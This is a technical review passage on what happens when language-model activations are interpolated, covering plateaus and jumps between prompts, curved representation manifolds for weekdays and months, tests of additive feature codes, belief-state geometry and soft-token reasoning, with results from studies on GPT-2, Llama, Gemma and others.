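Hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between the ends of a path that appeared to cross only one boundary, so a single neuron switching on does not explain a jump of this kind. The patches must therefore be much larger than the regions in which a network of simple on-off units computes a single linear function.

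GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma did not, and Janiak and colleagues did not explain why. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. The researchers suspected that more capable models make finer distinctions between similar prompts.

### How the layers build a plateau

Experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, show that the jump builds up layer by layer. When relative distance is measured after every layer instead of only the last, the curve starts out fairly gentle, and each layer flattens its ends and steepens its middle. The number of layers between intervention and measurement matters most for how sharp the curve becomes, although early layers sharpen it more than late ones. Similarly, Janiak and colleagues got smoother curves in Qwen2-1.5B when they intervened after layer 7 instead of layer 1, though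 a clear jump remained.

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an *MLP*, a small network that processes each position separately. Freezing one kind of block at a time shows which kind causes the plateaus. To freeze the attention blocks, the experimenter replaces each block's output with its average over the whole path, so that only the MLPs can respond to the changing mixture. This leaves the plateaus almost intact, whereas freezing the MLPs removes them.

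Attention and LayerNorm were both plausible causes. Attention's softmax can turn a steady change into a plateau and a jump, and LayerNorm restores shortened mixtures to a standard length. But a version of GPT-2 Large with a linear operation in place of LayerNorm has almost the same curves. This evidence is weaker than the evidence against attention, because LayerNorm was replaced in an ordinary GPT-2 Large that was then trained further, so other parts may have taken over its role. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also attribute the effect mainly to the MLPs, based partly on their own observations of newer models.

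Small changes at each layer can add up to a sharp jump. Suppose a point lies a fraction r of the way from A to B, and each layer moves it along that line by raising the odds r/(1−r) to the power 1.2. After one layer, the output goes from 10% to 90% of the way to B over 72% of the input path, compared with 80% for a straight line. After 20 layers, the power is 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38, and the same rise takes only 3% of the path. No single layer in this example has a sharp boundary, and the jump appears whether or not A and B are sums of reusable parts.

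### Real and artificial endpoints

If the later layers produced a jump between any pair of vectors, a jump would not be evidence about the endpoints. Finlayson and colleagues tested this with circular paths centred on the origin, which keep the vector's length constant. They measured how much the output a few layers later changed per degree of rotation. On a circle through two natural activations, the output changed slowly near each activation and faster between them. There was generally no such fast stretch between two artificial activations with similar statistics. The height of this peak in speed distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

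Vector length also distinguished artificial activations from natural ones. Natural activations usually get longer from layer to layer, but artificial ones often shrank at first. After more layers, they began to grow at about the natural rate, as if the model had gradually moved them toward the kind of activations it normally produces. Some of these experiments removed all the preceding text except a start marker, which isolates the MLPs but makes the setting less like ordinary use.

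Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether a sum of learned features behaves like a real activation, a question that bears more directly on composition. They used a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They made the simpler synthetic activations by replacing each active feature with another that occurs about as often. For the more structured ones, they also matched how closely the strongest feature's direction aligned with the others.

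They first moved real activations in GPT-2 small towards each kind of target in 100 equal steps and recorded where the output changed fastest.

| Target | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 |
| Structured sum of features | 43.5 |
| Simpler sum of features | 49.6 |
| Random vector with matching mean and covariance | 52.5 |

The structured sums behaved much like real activations when used as targets, but less so when used as starting points. The plateaus around them were weaker than those around real activations and about the same as those around random vectors. The simpler sums had the weakest plateaus. The SAE's approximation error contributed little to the gap between the structured sums and real activations.

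Giglemiani and colleagues took this as evidence that a real activation is more than an arbitrary "bag" of features. That is compatible with an additive code, because the code describes only the activations of inputs that can occur, and most random selections of features probably don't correspond to any text. The MLPs may well have learned to stabilise only the sums that occur in training.

### Mixing two feature directions

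In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) make the most direct attempt to connect plateaus with individual features. They argue that if a network corrects errors to protect its features, it should respond more readily to a disturbance along one feature than to an equally large disturbance split between two.

They found plateaus in their main model, Gemma-2-9B, so Janiak and colleagues' exception doesn't cover every Gemma model. They took 30 short passages, rotated the residual stream at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, and measured how far the second-to-last layer's output moved. The *plateau-breaking angle* α is the smallest rotation at which the median movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the maximum movement along the less responsive one.

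They tested three kinds of candidate feature, including *contrastive* directions. To get a contrastive direction for gender, for example, they averaged the difference between the activations for matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", using at least 30 such pairs. They then adjusted each pair of directions to be at right angles and mixed them in proportions set by an angle φ, from 0° (all of the first) to 90° (all of the second). With α₁ and α₂ as the plateau-breaking angles for the two pure directions, they fitted the curve

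(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

This is a *superellipse*. At p = 2 it is a circle in these rescaled coordinates, and as p grows it bulges towards a square.

The exponent p is easiest to estimate from an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, where the sine of the plateau-breaking angle is larger than for either pure direction by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

| p | Size of an even mixture needed to break the plateau, relative to a pure direction |
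|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.12 |
| No limit | 1.41 |

At p = 2, only the total size of the disturbance matters. In the limit of large p, each direction has its own threshold, and a disturbance along one doesn't help reach the other's threshold.

The fitted exponents for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
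| Most active SAE features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO (optimised to have a large effect on a later layer) | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| Principal components of the activations | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Averaged differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The averaged differences are the strictest control because they come from real activations, as the contrastive directions do, and differ only in lacking a shared concept. Gradually rotating the contrastive directions towards random ones lowered p from about 2.4 to 2.0. For contrastive directions, p stayed above 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, and when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layer, the threshold or the output measure. The effect is small, however. At the median p of 2.3, an even mixture has to be only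 about 5% larger than a pure direction to break the plateau.

It could be larger for the network's true features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran the same test on a small artificial network that removes noise from 4, 8 or 16 times as many features as it has neurons. Its true feature directions are known, and they gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. When the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. The contrastive directions in real models could be similarly imperfect. But the artificial network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so we can't use its exponents to estimate how far the contrastive directions are from the true ones.

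One contrastive pair, wealth and gender, had an exponent of 2.40. To check that combining the two directions was meaningful, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used them to steer Gemma-2-9B as it continued "The other day I met someone who". Steering towards poverty produced text about a man with no money for food, and steering towards female produced text about someone wearing earrings. Steering towards both produced text about a homeless woman who slept on the street. This is similar to how Kwon and colleagues combined attributes in diffusion models by adding their vectors, and it suggests that the later layers can respond to two parts at once. However, it is only one published example, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that interpretable steering doesn't prove that a direction is one of the model's own features.

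An exponent above 2 can occur even when wealth and gender do not interfere with each other. The test splits a disturbance of fixed size between two directions, so each gets about 71% of its full strength in an even mixture. In an additive code, a text about a poor woman would contain both at full strength, and their sum would pass any threshold that either part passes alone. One would expect a network that processes each part independently to have separate thresholds.

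Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention two other possible explanations for their results. Plateaus may reflect a general robustness that the model learned for other reasons, or the layers may pull stray activations back towards a representation manifold without treating any fixed direction as special. They had also hoped to discover features by searching for directions with a high exponent, but in preliminary experiments the search found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. A high exponent therefore seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

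### Do plateaus need superposition?

A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report argued that their results follow from two ordinary assumptions, neither of which requires the model to have more features than dimensions. The first is that the model behaves correctly on realistic inputs. Putting different worked examples before the same exam question shifts the activation slightly, but it shouldn't change a good model's answer much. Artificial activations don't correspond to any input, so nothing in training makes the model stable around them. The second assumption is that the model reads features along particular directions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random step barely moves the activation along any of these directions, whereas a step towards another real activation moves it along several.

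Heimersheim agreed that the experiments couldn't distinguish superposition from its absence. But he objected that correct behaviour needs explaining, since the layers must shrink the disturbance somehow. He added that real and random directions no longer differed when he intervened at layer 12 instead of layer 2, which suggests that the layers in between produce the difference. The MLP experiments support his objection and also show that one can describe the mechanism without mentioning superposition.

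The superellipse results don't establish superposition. At p = 2, the response can single out at most as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions, so a network that protects more features than that needs a larger exponent. But a larger exponent can also occur without superposition. In a network with one neuron per feature, where each neuron outputs the cube of its input, a disturbance from zero of x along one feature and y along another moves the output by √(x⁶ + y⁶), which gives p = 6. If the network had thousands of such neurons, random directions would give an exponent close to 2, as they did in the real models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested 33 contrastive directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, far too few to show that the model protects more directions than it has dimensions. In a post about the paper, they acknowledge that they can't show computation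 in superposition directly.

Other work suggests causes of robustness that have little to do with individual features. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, studied the few entries in an activation vector that grow far larger than the rest. They proved, for a simplified network, that large enough entries keep the vector away from the points where neurons switch on or off. In Pythia models, these entries and resistance to adversarial changes in the input grew at about the same time during training. In the 160-million-parameter version, setting the six largest entries to zero cut the share of predictions that survived an attack from 6.6% to 1.0%, while zeroing six random entries left it at about 6%. But removing the large entries also halved the model's ordinary accuracy, so some of the lost robustness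 may come from general damage to the model. They didn't measure plateaus between prompts.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in 5 of 7 major open-source model families. They conclude that adding up the layers' contributions isn't enough to explain a model's behaviour. This is a separate issue from whether a code is additive, which concerns how the vector at one layer depends on the input's factors.

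### Whether a jump counts against an additive code

By itself, it doesn't, because a readout can turn an additive code's steady movement into a jump, and the later layers of trained language models often do. Both sides of the dispute about superposition in fact start from features that are directions and can be added, and both expect plateaus. (Jumps can also occur because the straight line leaves a curved representation manifold, as may happen with the weekdays.)

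Finlayson and colleagues' experiments on languages show a jump along a direction that acts much like a reusable part. They averaged the layer 16 activations of Llama 3.1 separately for English and Chinese Wikipedia articles, then subtracted the English average from the Chinese one. Adding the resulting vector to the activations of 10,000 English tokens made the model produce a Chinese character 59% of the time and text in another script 17% of the time. The rest was punctuation and other neutral output. As they moved individual activations along the same direction, the model's most likely next token typically stayed English for a stretch, then switched to Chinese. An additive code predicts that one vector will have the same effect in many contexts, and the switch isn't evidence against the model representing language separately from content.

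The vector failed to switch some activations at any strength, mostly those in the middle of a word. On general web text, the best fixed strength produced 74.8% Chinese characters. Choosing the strength separately for each token, so that the result landed where the output is least sensitive, raised this to 77.9%. This variation means either that the code is only roughly additive or that the later layers respond differently in different contexts, but the steering results don't show which.

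For some factors, a jump is the correct output. There may be no sensible reply halfway between answering and refusing, just as there is no word halfway between "very" and "in". Finlayson and colleagues found two low-sensitivity regions along a refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Moving the activation at the first token of the response from one region to the other made the model refuse to answer "Why is the sky blue?"

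Plateaus make the equal-midpoint identity harder to test through a language model's output. Midpoints often fall close to the jump, where small differences grow. In the calculation with 20 layers, two points at 49% and 51% of the path end up at 18% and 82%, so a nearly additive code could look far from additive. On a plateau, clearly different vectors produce almost the same output. Comparing the midpoint vectors directly avoids both problems.

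## Running the test on language models: curved paths and mixtures

Straight-line interpolation can also fail because the values between the endpoints lie off the line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one direction. They grouped sparse-autoencoder vectors that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and checked whether the result could be split into independent parts. The days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century were among the best candidates in GPT-2, each arranged in order around a circle.

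To see whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They overwrote the circular part of the activation at the word "Monday" with the position for another day, and set everything else in that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral 7B, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, up to twice its radius. The highest-scoring day depended mainly on the angle, so a straight line across that plane should pass through the days in order. But they recorded only which day scored highest, so a word that wasn't a day could have scored higher. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it couldn't do the arithmetic reliably and got only 8 of the 49 questions right.

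### Why a concept's values form a bent curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, assume that each value of a concept has its own direction, which changes continuously with the value. Under this assumption, the representation manifold has the same overall form as the concept. Dates in the year form a loop, years in a century form a curve, and a concept with only seven values forms seven separate points. In GPT-2, the activations for the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a winding curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

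They argue that the winding lets later layers compute more with linear maps. Suppose a value z runs from 0 to 1. A linear map can't compute z² from an activation that contains only z, but it can compute any quadratic function of z from an activation that contains (z, z²). The values then no longer lie on a straight line. The midpoint of (0, 0) and (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), but the value 0.5 is represented by (0.5, 0.25).

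No single value of z has the code (0.5, 0.5), but this code gives the correct averages of z and z² for a variable that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. An experimenter looking for an intermediate value at the midpoint of two points on a curve can therefore find a mixture of the two values instead.

Modell and colleagues also connect distance along the curve with distance in meaning. Suppose that for nearby values the cosine similarity of their vectors is g(d²), where d is the distance between the values. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2g(d²), which for small d is about −2g′(0)d². Each small step in value therefore moves the activation by √(−2g′(0)) times the size of the step, and adding up the steps gives

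length of the path on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the path in the concept

A straight line takes a shortcut between distant values, so its length has no such fixed relation to the difference in meaning.

### Following the curve in Llama

Wurgaft and colleagues turned this into an interpolation experiment in May 2026. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for the day or month a given number of steps after another, the letter one or two places after another, and the age of someone a given number of years older than Alice. For each task they fitted a curve through the average layer 28 activation for each answer, as described earlier for weekdays. With s(u) for the point on the curve at position u, the curved path is

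π(t) = s((1−t)u₀ + t u₁)

This is a straight-line interpolation of the position along the curve instead of the activation.

They fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output distributions. Distances along the two curves matched closely, with correlations of 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for the other tasks. Straight-line distances between activations matched less well, with correlations from 0.36 for ages to 0.89 for weekdays.

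On the curved path, probability moved steadily from each answer to its neighbour. On the straight path, the jumps already described for weekdays appeared in all four tasks, and near the middle the probability of unrelated words sometimes exceeded that of any single answer. To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues defined an energy score, which is low when the outputs stay close to the curve of ordinary outputs:

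E = ∫₀¹ D(p(t)) dt, with D(p) = min over q of −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

Here p(t) is the output distribution at t, and q ranges over the curve of ordinary outputs. The sum inside the logarithm is the overlap of the two distributions. It is 0 when they have no answers in common and 1 when they are identical.

| Task | Questions | Energy, curved path | Energy, straight path | Fit of recovered path to curve (R²) | Fit of straight path to curve (R²) |
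|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 84 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 48 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 909 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The straight path's energy is on average about 2.8 times the curved path's, but this ratio exaggerates the weekday result. The energy is a sum over 50 points on the path. Dividing by 50 gives a typical overlap with ordinary outputs of about 98% on the straight weekday path and 99% on the curved one. For ages, the figures are 76% and 90%. The jumps between weekdays are real, but they must take up a small part of the path.

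The last two columns give the results of the reverse test. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the curve of ordinary outputs and used optimisation to find activations that would produce it. The search started from the straight line, but the path it found was closer to the activation curve than the line was. This result is only partly independent of the natural activations, because the search covered only 32 dimensions, chosen for how much natural activations vary along them. In three of the four tasks they also had to penalise activations of unusual length, because the optimiser could otherwise produce the chosen outputs with very long vectors, so the curve isn't the only set of activations that produces these outputs.

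Another difference between the paths is that the experimenters overwrote the whole activation on the straight path but only 64 dimensions on the curved path, where they kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. This could have given the curved path an unfair advantage. It can hardly matter for weekdays and letters, though, because the activations of their 49 and 48 questions span fewer than 64 dimensions, so they don't differ outside those dimensions. The energy ratio is about the same in those two tasks as in the other two, so this difference probably doesn't explain the result.

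### Two factors on a curved surface

Weekdays, months, letters and ages each vary along one factor, so they can't show whether a model combines parts. A fifth task has two factors. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned 25 unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the cells of a five-by-five grid, and gave Llama a text of 2,048 words produced by wandering at random from cell to neighbouring cell. The nouns have no such arrangement in ordinary text, so the model has to learn the neighbours from the prompt. (The method comes from earlier work on in-context learning.)

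The average activations for the 25 cells lay on a surface shaped roughly like half a sphere. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth surface through them, with the row and the column as its two coordinates. When they moved along one coordinate of this surface, the output passed smoothly through the cells of that row or column while the other coordinate stayed nearly fixed. When they moved in a straight line instead, the output jumped from one end to the other. They found the same contrast on a nine-by-nine grid rolled into a cylinder.

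This is the best example so far of why a failure of straight-line interpolation doesn't count against separate factors. Row and column can vary independently on a curved surface, and the straight line fails because it leaves that surface. Between two cells in the same row, the failure seems to be an abrupt jump from one cell to the other that preserves the row.

It is less clear how much the fitted sheet adds, because the experimenters specified which cell was in which row. Like the weekday curve, the sheet passes exactly through the averages, so it would give the right outputs at those points even if the 25 vectors were unrelated. The distances between cells are stronger evidence, because they show that the cells are arranged like a grid. Even straight-line distances between the cells' activations correlate at 0.90 with distances along the surface of outputs, and distances along the activation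 surface correlate with them at 0.99. Leaving some cells out of the fit would again be a better test of the control.

The result also doesn't establish an additive code. Some domes are additive, such as one whose height is a row term plus a column term, but a half-sphere isn't. Checking the equal-midpoint identity can distinguish them if the four cells are well chosen. The four corners of the grid are a bad choice because their diagonals have the same midpoint on any symmetrical dome. A corner, the centre and the two edge cells that complete the rectangle would be better.

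### A car in a valley

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small video model trained to predict the next frame of a simulated car trying to climb out of a valley. They interpolated between the encoder's activations for two positions on the slope. When they followed a straight line, the decoded frames showed a blurred car or one in an ambiguous place, and then the car jumped to its destination. When they followed the fitted curve instead, the frames showed the car driving up the hill.

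The frames are better evidence than the statistics here. Distances along the activation curve and the output curve correlated at 0.99, but the researchers computed the "output", a distribution over positions, from the activation's distance to the average activation for each position. This calculation almost guarantees a close match between the two curves, and it did not involve the decoder, which produces the frames.

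The two ends of the curve are also close together, because the encoder gives similar activations to the car at the far wall and the car at the goal, although these are at opposite ends of the track. A straight line between those two activations would be short and would skip the activations for the whole valley.

### The centre and spread of a distribution

*The Shape of Beliefs*, the study of predictions over numbers, gives a more direct answer about additivity. Its prompts were long lists of random numbers with a chosen mean and standard deviation. After about 100 numbers, Llama-3.2-1B predicted the next one with roughly the right distribution. The mean and standard deviation are factors that the experimenter can set independently, and varying either one traced a smooth, curved path in activation space.

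The researchers then tried to build the whole surface from the two curves. They took the activation for a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, then added the changes needed for a new mean and a new standard deviation. In an additive code, the sum would equal the activation for the new combination, but the predicted points clearly missed the real ones. The published comparison is a plot without an error figure, so the size of the error is hard to judge, but the additive code fails even when the paths can curve. The two factors apparently interact in the representation, even though the model handles both well.

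The same study shows that a widened distribution can also arise naturally, when the model is uncertain which distribution the numbers come from. When the numbers in a list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the centre of the model's prediction moved quickly, but the spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

### What the fitted curve takes for granted

A fitted curve depends on what the experimenter already knows about the concept. Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the letters, ages and grid cells, and read the order of the days and months from the angle around the circle. For the grid, they averaged over only five prompts. They studied only concepts that appear directly in the next token, and note that others, such as refusal or flattery, may not have such a simple geometry.

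The bigger uncertainty is whether the stretches between the averages mean anything. Gupta and colleagues found that the contrast between smooth late layers and stepped early ones also holds on Wurgaft and colleagues' own weekday questions. However, the smooth change comes from the token position of the answer, while the steps come from the word "Monday". Interventions at the answer position never succeeded before layer 18, so the smooth circle there may be a circle of answers the model is about to output, while the early one is a circle of days it has read.

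Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the gaps between days represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts too, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. When they moved an activation halfway to the next day in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by about a minute or less. Moving it the same distance in a direction that separates late from early, but doesn't run along the circle, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

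One of their controls is good evidence for an additive code. They took 32,799 web excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced the last word with each of the seven days. Different excerpts moved all seven activations by nearly the same amount in the plane of the circle. Removing this common shift reduced the scatter among activations for the same day from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius. If the seven shifts had been unrelated, subtracting their average would have reduced the scatter only to about 0.60. So the difference between the vectors for Monday and Tuesday depends little on the preceding text, which is Trager and colleagues' condition for additivity. The code isn't exactly additive, since some excerpts also enlarged or shrank the circle, and the measurement covers only two dimensions. Still, a model can apparently combine the day with the preceding text by something close to addition,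 even if nothing lies between Monday and Tuesday.

### When the midpoint should be a mixture

For some quantities, a weighted average of two activations has a precise meaning that isn't an intermediate value. Suppose a hidden machine switches between three states and emits letters with probabilities that depend on the state. An observer who sees only the letters can assign a probability to each state. This list of probabilities is the *belief state* η, and the best prediction of the next letter is p = ηM, where M is a fixed table with each state's letter probabilities. If the activation is also a linear function of the belief, h = a + ηB, then

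(1−t)h(η) + t h(η′) = a + [(1−t)η + tη′]B

The mixed activation is exactly the activation for the mixed belief, and the correct output is (1−t)p + tp′. An output split between two answers therefore passes the test, although it would fail on a path between two weekdays.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues reported in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024) that small transformers trained on such machines encode the belief state linearly. Balcells, Lee and colleagues extended this result to six ordinary language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (September 2026), prompting them with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden machines. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of machines, the probes recovered the belief states better than the next-letter probabilities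 alone would allow, so the activations contained more information about the hidden state than predicting the next letter required.

Balcells and colleagues also changed the model's belief by adding the vector e(η_target) − e(η_current) at the last few positions, where e(η) is the fitted activation for belief η. In the final third of the layers, this moved the model's predictions close to those the target belief implied, whereas inserting random beliefs did not. The targets were beliefs that some sequence of letters can produce, so the experiment doesn't show what happens halfway between two of them. That halfway belief may be one that no sequence produces, because the beliefs that can occur often form a pattern with many gaps.

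The layer should matter for such a path. Balcells and colleagues found that the activations also encode the logarithms of the next-letter probabilities, apparently computed from the belief. Mixing two activations before that computation should average the probabilities. Mixing after the last layer averages the scores, and therefore the logarithms. With p and p′ for the two endpoint distributions, and ignoring the final rescaling of the vector, the output is then proportional to

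p^(1−t) × p′^t

Averaging two probability distributions can give a very different result from averaging their logarithms. For two bell curves centred on 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, averaging the probabilities gives two humps and a standard deviation of 224. Averaging the logarithms gives one bell curve centred on 500, with the same standard deviation of 100 as the originals. *The Shape of Beliefs* mixed last-layer activations and found a much wider curve, so the model's scores must differ from those of perfect bell curves, perhaps because its probabilities fall off more slowly far from the centre.

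A linear belief code can still represent bell curves along a curved path. In the flat space of all distributions, the bell curves with a standard deviation of 100 form a bent curve, because the average of two of them is a mixture, which is generally not a bell curve. A straight line between two of them therefore leaves the family, as in the example with z and z².

Weekdays don't seem to follow this pattern. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the text favoured each day. Each of Llama's activations stayed near the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the text became less certain. If Llama encoded this uncertainty as a weighted average, an even split would have been halfway between the two days. When the weekdays were two or three days apart, the activations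 formed two separate groups. Almost no individual activations lay between the days, even though their average did, which is a good reason to check individual points before using an average as an endpoint.

### Mixing tasks and mixing words

An activation can also carry an instruction. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, recorded an activation from a prompt with a few worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites. When they inserted it into a prompt without examples, the model performed the same task on a new word. As a thought experiment, suppose we average two such *task vectors*, one meaning "give the opposite" and the other "translate into French", and the new word is "hot". If the average acted as a mixture, the model would split the probability between "cold" and "chaud". If the model followed only the stronger instruction, one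 of these words would get nearly all of it. If the output were "froid", French for "cold", the model would have applied both instructions, which would be evidence of composition. The test should not require the output to change gradually here, because there is no sensible word between "cold" and "chaud".

An experimenter can mix even earlier, in the input, by supplying the average of two tokens' *embeddings*, the fixed vectors that represent them. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) argues that models including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral treat their input as a continuous space, although their training text consists of separate tokens. However, any smooth network produces some output for an averaged embedding, so the interesting question is what the average represents in the later layers.

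A technique called *Soft Thinking* depends on the answer. Ordinarily, a model that reasons in writing picks one token at each step and reads it back in. With Soft Thinking, it reads back the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the probabilities it has just assigned:

s = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

*SofT-GRPO* (2025) describes this as exploring several lines of reasoning in parallel. The justification relies on a linear approximation. If F(e) is the probability of some final answer after reading embedding e, then the correct average over all choices is p₁F(e₁) + … + pₙF(eₙ), which equals F(s) when F is linear.

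Plateaus are a good reason to doubt that F is close to linear. In the earlier example, 20 layers together raised the odds between two endpoints to the power of 38. If a soft token is 60% one word and 40% another, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become about five million to one, and the line of reasoning from the second word disappears. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about real models, in which the strongest token dominates what follows. It also argues that a weighted average stays within the model's usual input space. This is true only in that the average lies among the embeddings. Like other mixtures, the average is usually shorter than its parts and may be far from every real token. Even *SofT-GRPO* notes that models don't interpret all such averages equally well.

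### Telling the outcomes apart

If there is a value between the endpoints, the full output distribution usually shows whether a midpoint is that intermediate value, a mixture of the endpoints or nonsense. The table uses invented figures for a path from Monday to Wednesday.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the path | 90% | 8% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| End of the path | 0.1% | 8% | 90% | 1.9% |
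| Midpoint is an intermediate value | 4% | 90% | 4% | 2% |
| Midpoint is a mixture | 45% | 8% | 45% | 2% |
| Midpoint averages the final scores | 19% | 50% | 19% | 12% |
| Midpoint is nonsense | 5% | 5% | 5% | 85% |

If the output passes through an intermediate value, Tuesday becomes far more likely than at either endpoint. In a mixture, Tuesday stays at 8% and the other two days swap probabilities linearly as t increases. Measuring the Hellinger distance between the actual output and (1−t)p + tp′ tests for a mixture at every point. Nonsense usually raises the probability of "anything else", but it can also mean that the model gives Saturday a high probability. On a plateau, the output stays close to the first or second row until it switches.

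The row for averaged scores shows why a smooth path in late layers can be misleading. Tuesday reaches 50% there only because it is a plausible second choice at both endpoints, while each endpoint's top choice is nearly impossible at the other. This can happen even if no layer represents Tuesday as lying between Monday and Wednesday. Before treating a smooth late-layer path as a fact about the representation, the experimenter should compute this average from the two endpoint distributions and check whether the path does better than the average.

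An even split between Monday and Tuesday could mean midnight, uncertainty about the day, or two half-strength answers. All three give the same percentages, but a second question can separate them, as Gupta and colleagues' question about the hour did. For longer answers, one can generate many complete continuations from the same midpoint. If the activation holds a mixture of two stories, each continuation should follow only one of them, and the share that follows each story should change in proportion to t.

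## Controls and direct tests of composition

A path can meet all four coherence criteria for reasons unrelated to how the network represents its inputs. The experimenter therefore needs to know what the same procedure would produce without an orderly representation.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy controls for smoothness that comes from the architecture. Untrained language models already have nearly straight curves, so a gradual path in a trained model is evidence of learning only if the untrained copy does worse on the other criteria.

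Random endpoints show whether the later layers produce the same curve between any two vectors. They should have the same lengths as the real activations and the same angle between them. Two independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, whereas real activations often share a large common component, so the angle between them is much smaller. The angle affects the length of the midpoint, which for two equally long vectors is only 3% shorter than they are at 30 degrees but 29% shorter at 90 degrees. Applying the same random rotation to both real activations preserves their lengths and the angle between them.

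Also testing a curved path helps avoid the opposite error of concluding that the network has no orderly intermediate values just because straight-line interpolation fails. As with the weekdays, some values should be held out when fitting the curve.

Blending two images directly in pixels identifies paths that would look good even without the network. How demanding this control is depends on the factor. If a red circle and a blue circle are in the same place, averaging their pixels gives a perfect purple circle, so a smooth colour path is hardly evidence of anything. Rotation is a much better test. In *Manifold Mixup*, Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on steeply tilted digits and tested them on slightly tilted ones. In one task, telling a 1 from a 7, accuracy was 63% without any mixing, 66% when the training data included pixel blends, and 99% when it included images made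 by mixing the true factors, such as the angle. A pixel blend of two tilted digits shows both digits superimposed, so it contains little information about the angles in between.

In a language model, the corresponding control is to blend the output probabilities of the two endpoints. This guards against mistaking an even split between two answers for an intermediate value.

### Identical outputs, different lines

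Even with all these controls, outputs alone cannot show how a network arranges its factors. Relabelling the latents, as described earlier, keeps every image the same but bends straight lines. If a smooth, reversible function φ replaces each latent z with φ(z), and the decoder first undoes φ, the straight line between φ(A) and φ(B) corresponds to

φ⁻¹((1−t)φ(A) + tφ(B))

in the old latents.

Three codes for coloured shapes serve as examples. As before, x runs from 0 (red) to 1 (blue), and y from 0 (circle) to 1 (square). Each code has a decoder that recovers x and y exactly.

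| Code | Shape halfway between a red circle and a blue circle | Midpoints of the two diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | Circle | Coincide |
| (x, y(1 + x)) | Circle | 0.5 apart |
| (x, y + x²) | A quarter of the way to a square | Coincide |

For any given object, all three models produce the same picture. The second uses the code from the earlier example, which interpolates well but isn't additive. The third uses an additive code, in which colour contributes (x, x²) and shape contributes (0, y), but interpolating in a straight line between the codes of two objects with the same shape doesn't preserve that shape.

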